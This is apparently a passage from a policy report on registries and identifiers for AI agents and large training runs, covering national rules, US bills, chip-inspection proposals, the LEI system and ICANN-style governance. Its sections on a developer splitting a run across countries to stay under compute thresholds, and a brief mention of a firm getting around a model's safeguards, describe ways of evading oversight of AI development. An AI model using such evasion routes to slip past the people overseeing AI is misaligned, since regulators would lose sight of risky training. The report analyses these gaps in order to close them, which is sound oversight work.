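The focus group can only make recommendations to the ITU's security committee, which writes the standards. That committee had 25 projects on agents by the end of June, 17 of them new that month, according to ITU-T Study Group 17's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026). One project would define a common data model for an agent's identity, and another would set security requirements for agents whose identities come from different systems. The committee asked the IETF to work with it on a shared approach to identity for people and agents, a subject that the IETF's working group on agent discovery has excluded from its charter.

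The same committee is responsible for X.509, the format of web certificates. The ITU published X.509 in 1988 as part of a plan for a worldwide directory, which nobody ever built in full. The certificate format came into use on the web anyway, and browser makers now decide which certificate authorities to trust. If the ITU's work on agents has a similar result, countries could share a format for credentials without sharing a root.

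Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agents in January 2026. In it, the authority asks organisations to give each agent its own identity, tie that identity to an accountable person or department, and keep the agent's permissions within those of the user it acts for. This is close to NIST's approach, in that the organisation keeps the record and no national body assigns the identifier.

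The EU's AI Act requires companies to register most "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, in an EU database. The database does not cover agents in general, so an ordinary shopping agent would not need an entry. Each entry describes a product, however many copies are in use. The Act also requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, so a hotel receptionist who takes a call from an agent should learn that the caller is a machine, but not necessarily who it belongs to.

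| Place | What the record would list | Who keeps it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, GB/Z 185 | Each agent | Registration service providers | Issuing codes, voluntary for now |
| United States, AI AGENT Act | Each company that offers consumer agents | The FTC | Senate bill |
| United States, Stop Rogue AI Act | Agents on an organisation's network | The organisation | House bill |
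| Singapore | Each agent | The organisation that uses it | Voluntary guidance |
| EU, AI Act | Each high-risk AI system | The European Commission | Law since 2024 |

### National registries before a shared root

Governments came late to the DNS. The root had been in use for almost 20 years when the UN summit began arguing about it in 2003. China's domain entered the root in 1990, and a German university ran the domain's main server until 1994. By 2003, the network effect kept even countries that disliked American control in the system.

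AI agents have no shared root yet, and China began issuing its agent codes without one. A government can create demand for its own system by requiring it for access to a large market. Mueller argued in 2001 that a populous country could overcome the network effect behind ICANN's root. His point is more relevant to agents because they have no established root to overcome.

However, separate systems would do less harm for agents than in the DNS. An address on a poster has to lead everyone to the same site, but an agent can show a Chinese code to a Chinese service and a domain name to a European one. The main drawback is repeated registration. A company whose agents trade in 30 countries might have to pass 30 sets of checks, which a large retailer could afford more easily than a small exporter. A fraudster removed from one national registry could also keep operating under an identifier from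 another.

China may try to spread its system before others settle on their own. Yicai reports that the organisers have published an English translation of GB/Z 185, plan Russian and Arabic versions, and want to promote it in Southeast Asia. SESEC thinks China is highly likely to propose its protocols to ISO, the ITU and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Other countries could adopt the Chinese format and still run their own registries, as they do with X.509. They would depend on China much more if they also accepted codes from Chinese providers, or a Chinese body at the top of the hierarchy.

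### An agent that crosses a border

Suppose a manufacturer in Shenzhen uses an agent with a Chinese identity code to order bearings from a supplier in Stuttgart. The supplier's software receives the code with a signed credential. To check the signature, the software needs the public key of the Chinese provider that issued the credential, so somebody must have put that key on a list the supplier accepts.

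A valid signature would show that the provider had vouched for the agent, but not how carefully the provider had checked the manufacturer. To confirm that the manufacturer had allowed the agent to spend €40,000, the supplier would need a separate statement of the agent's permissions, signed by the manufacturer.

The supplier would also want to check that nobody had revoked the credential. It could query the provider's server in China, but the provider would then learn whom the manufacturer was buying from, and the order would have to wait if the server was unreachable. Credentials that expired after an hour would make the query unnecessary, but a revoked agent could keep trading for up to an hour.

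If the agent orders ten times too many bearings and the manufacturer refuses to pay, the supplier might need the agent's logs, which are in China. Chinese law forbids organisations there from giving stored data to foreign courts without official approval, so a German judge could wait a long time for them. The supplier would do better to collect the manufacturer's legal name and a signed authorisation before shipping anything.

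The German supplier could face the reverse problem if China makes its codes mandatory for foreign agents, because the supplier's own agent may then need one before it can buy from a factory in Shenzhen. Under Warner's draft, a German company offering shopping agents to Americans would likewise have to register with the FTC before the agents could use the platforms' new interfaces, even if a European registry had already approved the company.

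Mutual recognition would let an agent use its home registration abroad. Gottheimer's comparison with cars is useful here, because a French car can drive in Germany with its French number plate. The two countries accept each other's registrations, and a country sign distinguishes cars with the same number. No world vehicle registry is necessary. But police can stop a car at the roadside, and France and Germany agree about what counts as one car. Countries that wanted the same arrangement for agents would have to settle at least these points:

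- **What an entry must prove.** A Chinese entry covers one agent, while an FTC entry would cover a company. The simplest common requirement is that every entry leads to a legally responsible person or organisation.
- **How carefully registries check owners.** A supplier might accept a basic check for a €40 order but not for one of €40,000, so the countries would need shared levels.
- **Whose revocations count.** If Germany automatically honoured every Chinese revocation, a political order from Beijing could stop a company's agents in Germany too. If it ignored them all, an agent with a stolen key could keep trading there.
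- **Who can see the evidence.** Courts need a way to obtain an owner's identity and an agent's logs within a fixed time.
- **Whose law decides if an order is binding.** This is hard enough within one country. Davis Wright Tremaine note that Warner's bill does not settle when an agent can bind its user, or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent exceeds its authority.

Technical standards can help with some of this. Study Group 17 wants agents from different jurisdictions to authenticate each other without custom-built connections, and lists shared data models, trust anchors and consistent revocation among the requirements. Governments would still need to agree with each other on access to evidence and choice of law.

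The EU already has a working model for recognizing electronic signatures and company seals across borders. Each member state publishes a list of the issuers it has approved, and the European Commission publishes a list of those lists. A qualified seal from an Estonian issuer is therefore valid in Portugal, even though Portugal never examined the issuer. The shared list also saves negotiation, since 20 countries would need 190 separate agreements (20 × 19 / 2) to cover every pair, but only 20 entries on a common list.

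Whoever keeps such a list has some of the power of a root, because removing a country would affect all its issuers at once. EU members can accept this because they share a legislature and a court that can settle disputes about the list. China, the United States and the EU share no such institutions, so recognition is more likely to start among countries that already trust each other's company registers and courts. In the meantime, the supplier in Stuttgart will probably keep asking for payment in advance.

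## Would a registry of large training runs need a single root?

A registry of training runs would work more like a planning office than like the DNS. A developer would file an entry, and officials would read it and might ask questions weeks later. The entry would list the developer, the run's location, computing power and dates, and the resulting model.

The usual measure of computing power is the total number of arithmetic operations, and several laws set a threshold of 10^26. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take about 8,000 years to perform that many, so a developer would need about 32,000 such chips to finish in three months. Few organisations can afford them, so the registry would probably hold hundreds of entries rather than millions.

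Secrecy would be a problem for a registry of large training runs, while clashing names and slow lookups would matter little. The DNS is useful because anyone can read it, but if anyone could read this registry, a rival company or a foreign intelligence service could learn a lot from the entry for a run in progress.

### Proposals to register models

The best-known early proposal, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), called for each government to keep a registry of models slightly more capable than GPT-4, then the most advanced. Developers would confidentially describe a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, without handing over the model itself. Anyone who deployed or used an unregistered model would break the law, and a developer that lied could lose its registration.

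Hadfield and colleagues wanted only information, at least at first, which was a modest request for its time. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI was openly advocating licences for powerful models in 2023. But if using an unregistered model is illegal, whoever can remove a model from the register can ban it.

Hadfield and three co-authors later worked out the details in *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser et al., 2024). They would add the model's architecture, the hardware, the results of safety tests and the measures that protect the model from theft. Developers would confirm or update each entry twice a year. Most of it would stay confidential, but every model would have a public identifier. Businesses would have to check that a model was registered before using it, much as some American employers use E-Verify to check that a new employee may work. McKernon and colleagues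 want national governments to run the registries because fines and bans depend on national courts.

Both proposals would have developers register a model before they deploy it. By then the training run is over, and the developer may have been using the model internally for months. An official who wanted to intervene earlier would need a registry of runs.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should cover large developers instead of particular models. A list of companies is easier to maintain, and a company can't get off it by splitting a training run into smaller ones. But such a list would not show when the next large run was due to start.

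### How could an inspector check an entry?

A developer could understate a run or leave it out altogether. From outside a data centre, an illegal run looks the same as a legal one, because both use the same chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way for governments to check, either on their own companies or on each other:

1. Countries that produce AI chips track each chip to its owner, so that nobody can quietly build up a hidden stock.
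2. Software built into the chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of each run, including the training data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, and the developer has to match each snapshot to a transcript.
5. The two sides repeat parts of the training to confirm that the transcript would really have produced those weights. The procedure is meant to keep the data and the model secret from the inspectors.

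Random checks are efficient. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random, the chance that they miss all the chips used for that run is about 0.99^300, or 5%.

Shavit presents this as a design with unsolved technical problems. Hundreds of thousands of chips sold before 2023 may lack the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to find them. The method also can't detect small runs or stop someone from copying a finished model.

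Tracking chips has proved difficult too. At hearings in December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Huang said he had been unaware of it. If the largest maker of AI chips can lose track of some of them, an inspector can't assume that a developer's list of chips is complete.

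### What do developers already have to report?

No law now in force creates a general registry of training runs, but several require developers to notify an authority about large models or the services built on them.

| Place | What triggers the duty | What the authority receives | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | More than 10^25 operations in training | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks | August 2025 |
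| California | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and summaries of internal risk assessments from the larger companies | January 2026 |
| New York | The same thresholds as California | Incident reports to an office in the Department of Financial Services, and a statement identifying each of the larger companies | January 2027 |
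| China | A public service that could sway opinion or mobilise people, whatever its size | The provider's details and a self-assessment, filed with the internet regulator | 2022, extended to generative AI in 2023 |

The EU's rule comes closest to registering a run. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", although the developer can argue otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which can be well before training ends. This duty covers any company that places such a model on the EU market, even if it trained the model elsewhere. The Commission publishes a list of the models but leaves out trade secrets.

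California relies more on publication. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes the core requirement as a public plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone design a biological weapon. Companies must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, but they don't have to tell the state when they start a training run. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* counts three states with laws of this type, and the third is apparently Illinois.

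China's system covers services offered to the public. A company that trains a huge model and uses it only internally has nothing to file, while a company that opens a much smaller chatbot to the public must file.

The United States briefly had a national reporting requirement for large training runs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report current and planned runs above 10^26 operations, along with their security measures and who owned the resulting weights. McKernon and colleagues noted in 2024 that no model had crossed the threshold. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports that September, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had adopted the rule.

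### What would the federal bills add?

The main bills in Congress concentrate on companies and finished models. Under the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would keep a public register of developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. A lab with no revenue could therefore train a model above 10^26 operations without registering, though it would still have to publish a report on the model and disclose serious incidents. The heaviest duties would fall on companies that had spent $10 billion, of which there are roughly five, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

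Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and two rival bills have appeared. Hashim and colleagues write that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest towards licensing, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and let the regulator require limits on how fast a company's models improve, or on the inputs to their development. If those inputs included computing power, officials could hardly enforce the limit without a record of training runs. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months.

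None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", so companies would keep filing in California and New York.

Other bills would add more recipients:

- The Energy Department would test models above a computing threshold before release, under a bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.
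- The Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure by certain AI companies, as Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reports. An earlier transparency bill, summarised by the law firm Alston & Bird, would also make developers disclose the computing power they used in training.
- The Register of Copyrights would keep a public database of notices listing the copyrighted works in each model's training data, according to PYMNTS's *Senators Introduce Bill to Require Disclosure of AI* (2026).

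If Congress passed all of these, a single model could have files at four federal offices. A common number would help officials match the files, and no office would have to give up its own.

### A run in two countries

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.6 × 10^26 operations, half in country A and half in country B. Each country registers only runs that use more than 10^26 operations on its own territory. The developer uses 0.8 × 10^26 in each, so neither country registers the run. By splitting a run evenly across ten such countries, the developer could keep almost 10^27 operations off every register.

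Part of the remedy is to count all the computation used to train a model. The EU and California already do this, and so does the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which adds later fine-tuning to the original run. Under such a rule, the developer would have to declare all 1.6 × 10^26 operations to both countries. But each country can inspect only its own data centres. If the developer declared to A only the 0.8 × 10^26 operations run there, A would have no record of the rest.

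A shared run identifier could connect the two halves. The developer could generate a random number for the run, and both countries could require it on a report of any computing above a much lower threshold, say 10^25 operations. They would then compare their reports. Whether this works depends on country B:

| What country B does | What the two countries' records show |
|---|---|
| Doesn't require the identifier | One run of 0.8 × 10^26 operations in A, with nothing to match it |
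| Requires the identifier but can't check it | Two unrelated runs of 0.8 × 10^26, because the developer gave each country a different number |
| Requires the identifier and checks it | Two parts of one run, adding up to 1.6 × 10^26 |

Checking the declaration would require examining the training itself, using something like Shavit's scheme. If the two sites train the model at the same time, they have to keep exchanging updates. An inspector in A who repeated part of the training with only A's data would not reproduce the weights saved on A's chips, because B's updates would be missing. The inspector would know that the declaration was incomplete, but would still need B's records to measure the rest of the training.

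The developer could avoid that check by doing the first half of the training in A and moving the model to B for the second half. The records in A would be consistent with a finished run of 0.8 × 10^26 operations. Only an inspector in B could notice that training there had started from an already well-trained model, and ask where it came from. So both countries have to check, and a developer who wants to hide half a run will choose a country that doesn't.

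### The case for one international register

With a single register, officials could add up the parts of a run in one place. Its members would also have to agree on what to count. Suppose a developer uses 0.9 × 10^26 operations for the original training and another 0.2 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers. The model exceeds a 10^26 threshold only if both stages count. Countries with different definitions could exchange all their records and still disagree about which models belonged on the register.

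A single registry would save developers from describing the same model to a dozen governments, and a hospital in Brazil could check an American model as easily as an American hospital could. McKernon and colleagues add that governments could share information quickly in an emergency, as they do about disease outbreaks. They suggest that countries begin by recognising each other's registrations and perhaps adopt a common registry later. In the EU, companies that make or import more than one tonne of a chemical a year already register it with one European agency instead of 27 governments.

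But the EU has common institutions to run such a registry, and great powers do not usually compete over chemical companies. A global registry would contain the location, dates and size of every large training run. If it followed the design of McKernon and colleagues, it would also describe how each developer protects its models. A thief who broke into it could pick out a valuable model with weak protection. A break-in at a national registry would expose only that country's entries.

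Even without a theft, the register could do harm by encouraging a race, a risk that McKernon and colleagues mention. If officials in one country learned that a company in another had begun a run ten times larger than any before, they might urge their own companies to hurry. But secrecy can also make a race worse, if each side assumes that the other is further ahead than it is.

Governments may refuse to join, and the runs they kept to themselves would often be the ones others most wanted to know about. Even members would probably exempt their armed forces. The EU's AI Act does not apply to military systems, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

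Shavit replies that rivals have accepted intrusive checks when they gained something in return. Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random under the START treaties because it could be sure that the United States was keeping to the same limits. This is a good precedent for checking a limit that both sides want, but a weaker one for a register without limits, because a government would give away secrets and get only other governments' declarations in exchange.

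A full international register therefore seems premature, but countries could solve the split-run problem by exchanging only the identifier, number of operations and dates of each run above the lower threshold. They would not need to share the developer's name, the training data or the location of the chips. If two reports had the same identifier, the countries involved could ask the developer for more information.

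### Who can say no?

Discussions of a "global registry" tend to combine a numbering scheme, a database and an authority that can stop a run, though each could exist without the others.

Numbering training runs doesn't require a root, because random numbers are enough to tell them apart. In a more formal system for medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration keeps a database of device identifiers but lets several outside agencies issue them under common rules.

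A database can be useful without giving anyone a veto. Under the EU's system, a developer informs the Commission but doesn't need its permission to continue training. The proposals of Hadfield and of McKernon are harder to classify because they would prohibit the use of unregistered models. This would still be a notification system if the registry had to accept every complete and truthful form, but it would be a licensing system if officials could refuse a form because they considered the model dangerous. If a single international registry had that power, one refusal could close every member's market to a model.

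Authority can also exist without a register. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control order that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 worldwide. According to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, the order followed a report from another company that had found a way around the model's safeguards, rather than a systematic evaluation. The officials who received the report had not been involved in the earlier safety tests. A good register might have better informed the officials' decision, but they didn't need one to stop the model, because Anthropic is an American company and has to obey American orders.

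The July FRONTIER Act would have given a similar power a clearer legal basis. The Commerce Secretary could have suspended a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on preliminary evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk, or for 90 days after a formal finding. The developer could have challenged the order in court. Because the power covered development, the Secretary could have used it to halt a run in progress, but only if someone had told the Secretary about the run in time.

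Removing a training run from an international registry would not stop it, just as revoking an agent's identifier doesn't stop the agent. The chips would keep running until the developer, the data centre's owner or the local police switched them off.

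## Who could hold a single root for AI, and on what terms?

At least five candidates could try to hold a root for AI agents or training runs: ICANN, an industry foundation, a UN agency, a group of governments, or the large AI companies, which might come to hold it without anyone choosing them. Finance already has another arrangement, in which regulators, a nonprofit and dozens of issuers together give companies a worldwide identifier.

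### Five candidates

The strongest argument for ICANN is that it already coordinates a root that works everywhere. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law gathered 25 people from cloud companies, domain registrars, governments and standards bodies at a security conference in 2026, and favoured the DNS over the alternatives. It objected that company platforms can find only agents on the same platform, that central registries may lock customers in, and that some systems built into telephone networks could come under state influence. Names under an organisation's own domain avoid dependence on these systems.

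The main objection is that ICANN takes little interest in who uses a name or what for. Esther Dyson, its founding chair from 1998 to 2000, calls it "pretty laissez-faire" as a regulator in *Know your .agent!* (2026), because it leaves such matters to each registry. She now advises the Agent Community Foundation, which wants to run .agent and hold its registrants to rules on transparency and liability. ICANN would still look after the root but would not have to judge any agents. The foundation hopes to qualify as a community applicant, which would spare it an auction it can't afford, and Dyson expects a decision in 2027.

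Dyson would also require everyone who registers a .agent name to have liability insurance, since an insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has good reason to examine the agent first. Victims would then have someone to claim against, which a basic ANS registration doesn't provide. But the rule would cover only owners who chose .agent, and a new developer with no safety record might use a .com name instead if the premium were too high.

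The Linux Foundation already hosts ANS and AGNTCY. Rival companies are used to sharing software there, and anyone who dislikes its decisions can copy the code and develop it separately. A registry is harder to copy than its software, because everyone who relies on it would have to switch too. The companies that pay the highest membership fees each appoint a director, so firms that sell agent services could heavily influence the rules. The foundation is also American. In October 2024 the Linux kernel project removed about a dozen Russian developers from its list of maintainers to comply with sanctions. ICANN has never faced a similar legal demand over .ru.

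The ITU has 194 member states and decades of experience with international registers. It assigns the country codes in telephone numbers and records which countries may use which radio frequencies and satellite positions. As a treaty organisation it has legal immunity, so a creditor could not freeze its bank accounts. But only governments vote there, and they can use its registers for their own ends. In the late 1980s Tonga, with about 100,000 people, claimed 16 satellite positions and later leased foreign companies some of those it obtained. A new UN body would have the same voters and would probably get little American support. CircleID reports that the US delegation at an AI summit in India in February 2026 rejected "global governance of AI".

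A smaller group of governments could act without waiting for everyone. In *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, Bayer wants the EU to start a body in which states, companies, researchers and civil society take part. It would deal only with catastrophic risks, mainly through a register of APIs, the interfaces through which customers' software reaches a model that stays on its developer's computers. If someone broke the rules, the body could remove an API from the register or revoke its access keys. ICANN would create a top-level domain, .aiapi, for the approved interfaces.

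Bayer accepts that people could bypass the register by using unregistered or private APIs. They could also download a model and run it themselves. Mark Datysgeld argues in a comment on CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* that AI models have no equivalent of the DNS root, because anyone can copy a model's weights, retrain it and carry on independently. The political obstacle may be even greater, because the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, would have to let a body started by the EU block their companies' products.

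The large AI companies could end up holding the root because nobody else acts in time. They already have their customers' account details and logs of what many agents do, and they can cut an agent off in seconds without a treaty. However, they compete with many of the developers whose agents they would be registering. An agent can use a name under any domain, so Balazs Nemethi, who founded the Agent Community Foundation, exaggerates when he tells Dyson that AI companies would probably "control the naming layer for every AI agent" if they won .agent at auction. A company would have far more power than the owner of .agent if its assistant had a billion users and it decided which other agents that assistant would deal with.

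### The Legal Entity Identifier

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, other banks and their regulators could not quickly work out how much they stood to lose. Lehman had thousands of subsidiaries, and there was no common way to identify them. In 2011 the G20 governments asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, to recommend how to run a worldwide identifier for companies.

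Banks had tried to create a global legal entity identifier themselves and failed. FSB's *A Global Legal Entity Identifier for Financial Markets* (2012) gives two reasons. Everyone had to agree on one scheme, and the network effect that protects ICANN's root worked against a new identifier, because the first companies to join would gain little. The FSB also warned that companies forced to join would be easy to overcharge. It therefore recommended fees that only covered costs, free access to the data and competition between issuers.

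The resulting Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies one company, fund or other organisation. It deliberately contains no country code, so it stays correct if the organisation moves. The FSB's *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019) describes three levels of control. The number of issuers in the table comes from RapidLEI's *Accredited LEI Issuers*.

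| Level | Who | Main jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory Oversight Committee | More than 70 public authorities (2019) | Sets policy and supervises the foundation |
| Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) | A nonprofit that the FSB established in 2014 | Accredits issuers and publishes all the data in one database |
| Issuers | 39 companies and public bodies (March 2026) | Check applicants, assign codes and renew them |

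An issuer checks a company's name, address and other details against a reliable source, such as the national business register. The company has to confirm these details every year, usually for a fee. In 2019 a first code cost $65 or less in almost every country, of which $11 went to GLEIF. In 2016 the largest issuers had charged $160 or more.

Companies adopted the LEI mainly because regulators made them. Of the 101 rules that the FSB counted in 2019, 49 required at least some companies to have one. In most of the countries it reviewed, LEIs identified the reporting party for nearly 100% of off-exchange derivatives by value. Outside the derivatives and securities markets, few companies had one. Even in Canada, the EU and the United States, only 2% to 7% of eligible organisations had a code. Many small companies saw little benefit in paying for a system that mostly helped regulators and large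 banks. Three years later, the FSB was still looking for remedies in *Options to Improve Adoption of the LEI* (2022). The number of rules has since grown. LEI Worldwide (2026) lists 122 entries for the EU and 60 for the United States, though some only recommend the code or accept it as an option.

There were 3.1 million active LEIs at the end of June 2026, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026), up from 1.4 million in 2019. But 38% of them were overdue for their annual check. In China 97.8% were overdue, although the FSB had found in 2019 that Chinese companies paid nothing for their LEIs. Low fees evidently don't keep a register accurate if companies have no other reason to update it. An agent registry would be even harder to keep accurate, because agents change much more often than companies' addresses.

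### From companies to their agents

GLEIF has also created a digital version, the verifiable LEI, which lets a company prove its identity and delegate authority with signed credentials. ISO has made it part of the LEI standard, as Identity Week's *ISO standardises GLEIF's digital organisational identity* reports. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper that is not official policy, proposes extending the chain to agents:

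1. An issuer that GLEIF has approved gives a company a signed credential containing its LEI.
2. A second credential identifies the company's finance chief and that person's role.
3. The finance chief gives an agent a mandate, such as permission to exchange currency up to a fixed amount until a fixed date.
4. The agent sends the whole chain to a payment provider along with its order.
5. The provider checks the signatures, confirms that nobody has revoked the mandate and makes sure that the order falls within it.

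The provider learns which company controls the agent and what that company has allowed it to do. GLEIF expects a universal identity standard for agents to take a long time, and suggests that knowing who controls an agent and what it is allowed to do may be enough for now. This is the thin identity that Arbel and colleagues describe, with a statement of permissions added. An identity based on the LEI wouldn't cover a private person who runs an agent at home, because the LEI is for organisations. It also wouldn't expose everyone who hides behind a shell company, since the register records parent companies but not the people who ultimately own them.

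Checking the chain could be slow. GLEIF considers about 28 million small consumer purchases a day in the United States, each with four linked credentials. If the provider has recently stored the keys and revocation records, a check takes about a millisecond, so one server could do a day's checks in under eight hours. If the provider has to fetch them, a check takes several seconds, and at five seconds each, a day's checks would need about 1,600 servers working all day. Providers would therefore rely on stored records, and for a while they might accept a mandate the company had already cancelled.

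The agent credential is still a proposal. Its exact format is unsettled, as is whether an agent could pass part of its mandate to a sub-agent. Hood has sent the IETF a separate draft, *AGTP-LEI* (2026), for linking agents to LEIs. In *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* (2026), Kech, GLEIF's chief executive, describes a prototype that lets a customer check during a call that a voice agent belongs to the company it names, but he says it is not yet a product. The supply of verifiable LEIs is also at an early stage, although six approved issuers joined in 2025, according to GLEIF's *Annual Report 2025*.

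The LEI has a stronger claim than any of the five candidates to identify the companies behind agents. Regulators in China, the EU and the United States already refer to it in their rules, and no country has to accept another's company register as superior. However, verifiable LEIs are more centralised than the codes themselves, because they all depend on the keys of GLEIF, which describes itself as their "root of trust".

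### Should anyone copy ICANN?

Milton Mueller values ICANN because people outside government make its decisions. In CircleID's *Why We Need to Discard the Word “Multistakeholder”*, he complains that the word hides this, because a UN agency can invite everyone to speak and then let governments decide alone. He learned at ICANN before 2016 that participation without accountability is "easily abused, and often meaningless", and he now values its independent reviews as a kind of court. Georgia Tech reports that his 2025 book applies the lesson to AI. In it, he warns that states often turn technologies into weapons or put surveillance ahead of the public good, and he suggests looking at industry self-regulation or new transnational bodies instead.

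His argument is persuasive for a registry that only keeps records, but weaker for one that supervises AI developers, because the private organisations with the most expertise are often the ones that need supervising. ICANN's critics see a similar problem in the domain business. Leibovitch (2025), writing on a mailing list for ICANN's individual users, calls ICANN's process a "smokescreen" that lets an industry regulate itself, and says the only outside authority ICANN answers to is California's attorney general. Yet Leibovitch thinks the technical committees look after the infrastructure well.

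Komaitis (2023), in *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*, draws three lessons: bring many kinds of people into the discussion, include poorer countries from the start, and give civil society a voice. These are sensible rules about who should take part, but they don't settle Mueller's question of who decides. Getting people to take part can also be difficult. Dyson recalls that ICANN's committee for ordinary users struggled to interest them because domain names mattered so little in their lives. They might care more about a registry that could switch off an assistant they used every day.

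Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher who has long been active in ICANN, doubts that anyone could repeat the ICANN experiment. In *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, published on CircleID, he attributes ICANN's success partly to luck. The internet was just becoming commercial, the US government wanted to hand over the work, and a group of capable engineers was ready to shape the new system. Names also had to be unique, so registries could charge for them and the fees could support ICANN. Mok adds that no sane person now wants "one world, one AI".

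That last remark is true of AI models but has little bearing on registries. The DNS gives every website a unique name without requiring websites to be alike. Mok's stronger point is that governments and large companies already dominate AI governance, which leaves much less room for a body like the early ICANN.

Sophia Bekele, who had fought ICANN over .africa, replied to Mok on CircleID on 6 March 2026, taking him to be offering ICANN as a model for AI. Mok answered that he had meant the opposite, and Bekele then quoted a 2024 post in which he had called ICANN a "potential model". They now agree that ICANN's narrow technical job makes it unsuitable for governing AI, but still disagree about whether its accountability works. Mok calls it flawed but not merely "performative", while Bekele thinks claimants can win and still get nothing.

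Her new example is .persiangulf. That case lasted 11 years and cost over $274,000 in panel fees, then ended in January 2026 because the claimant company had been dissolved in 2018. A dissolved company is a poor example of someone denied a remedy. But if, as Bekele says, nobody noticed the dissolution for almost eight years, the process was far too slow to help a developer whose product was off the market.

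### Five terms, and the power to bar

The disputes over names and addresses suggest five terms that a holder should accept in writing before it takes over. A registry that only keeps records can meet all five more easily than one that can also bar an agent or a training run.

The mandate should be narrow. ICANN could turn down Ukraine's request over .ru because punishing Russia was not its job. It couldn't use that defence over .xxx, because its own rules required it to judge whether an industry supported a domain. A registry with the power to bar agents or training runs can't avoid judgement entirely, but it can confine itself to facts it can check, such as a stolen key, a false owner or a training run that the developer failed to declare. National regulators would then decide which agents and models are too dangerous. Bayer's organisation would make that decision itself. Limiting that organisation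 to catastrophic risks would help only a little, because experts disagree about which models pose them.

Policy and clerical work should belong to separate bodies. In January 1998 Postel could redirect several root servers with an email, partly because the operators were used to one man who both made the rules and kept the records. In the LEI system, the regulators' committee sets policy but doesn't assign codes. Separation matters more when a registry can bar people, because a clerk can refuse an order that doesn't come from the proper body. It also slows decisions, so the clerks need a way to act in emergencies. If an agent were emptying bank accounts, they could suspend its entry immediately for, say, 72 hours, and the suspension would lapse unless the policy body confirmed it.

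Anyone harmed by a decision should be able to appeal to an outside reviewer who can reverse it. ICM waited almost six years for .xxx, and DotConnectAfrica won its review but never got .africa. Delays like these would seriously harm an AI developer. If the registry stopped a training run on 32,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, leaving them idle would cost about $1.5 million a day. The developer would soon put the chips to other uses, but after two years of arbitration the planned model would be obsolete. A reviewer would need to decide within days, see confidential evidence and be able to order the registry to let the run proceed. An automatic end date for any suspension would also help, like the 45-day limit on emergency suspensions in the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

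The people who depend on the registry should be able to move it. The internet's protocol engineers can leave ICANN with six months' notice, while AFRINIC's members had no second African registry to go to. The FSB planned for this from the start in its 2012 recommendations, which let companies take their codes to another issuer, called for rules on issuer bankruptcy, and allowed the regulators' committee to take back any power it had delegated. When the Zagreb Stock Exchange stopped issuing LEIs in spring 2026, about 2,200 codes moved to a new Croatian issuer, according to GLEIF.

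Moving an entry between issuers is more complicated if agents can be barred, because the bar has to follow the entry. Otherwise a barred agent could get a clean record by changing issuers. A registry of training runs is hard to move because its files are confidential. A new operator would need them, and a backup kept for that purpose would give thieves a second place to steal them from.

No single country's courts should be able to paralyse the registry. Cloud Innovation had AFRINIC's bank accounts frozen in Mauritius before a judge had decided the case. A treaty or an agreement with the host country could protect a registry's records and operating funds from such orders, much as the ITU's immunity protects its own.

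Immunity is much harder to justify if the registry can also bar people, because a developer whose run it stopped would have no court to turn to. Governments would be reluctant to let an immune body abroad stop a run on their territory, and would not let it protect a run they wanted to stop. The immunity should therefore cover only the records and the money needed to keep them. Each country's authorities would decide which agents and training runs to bar there, and would have to defend those decisions in its courts.
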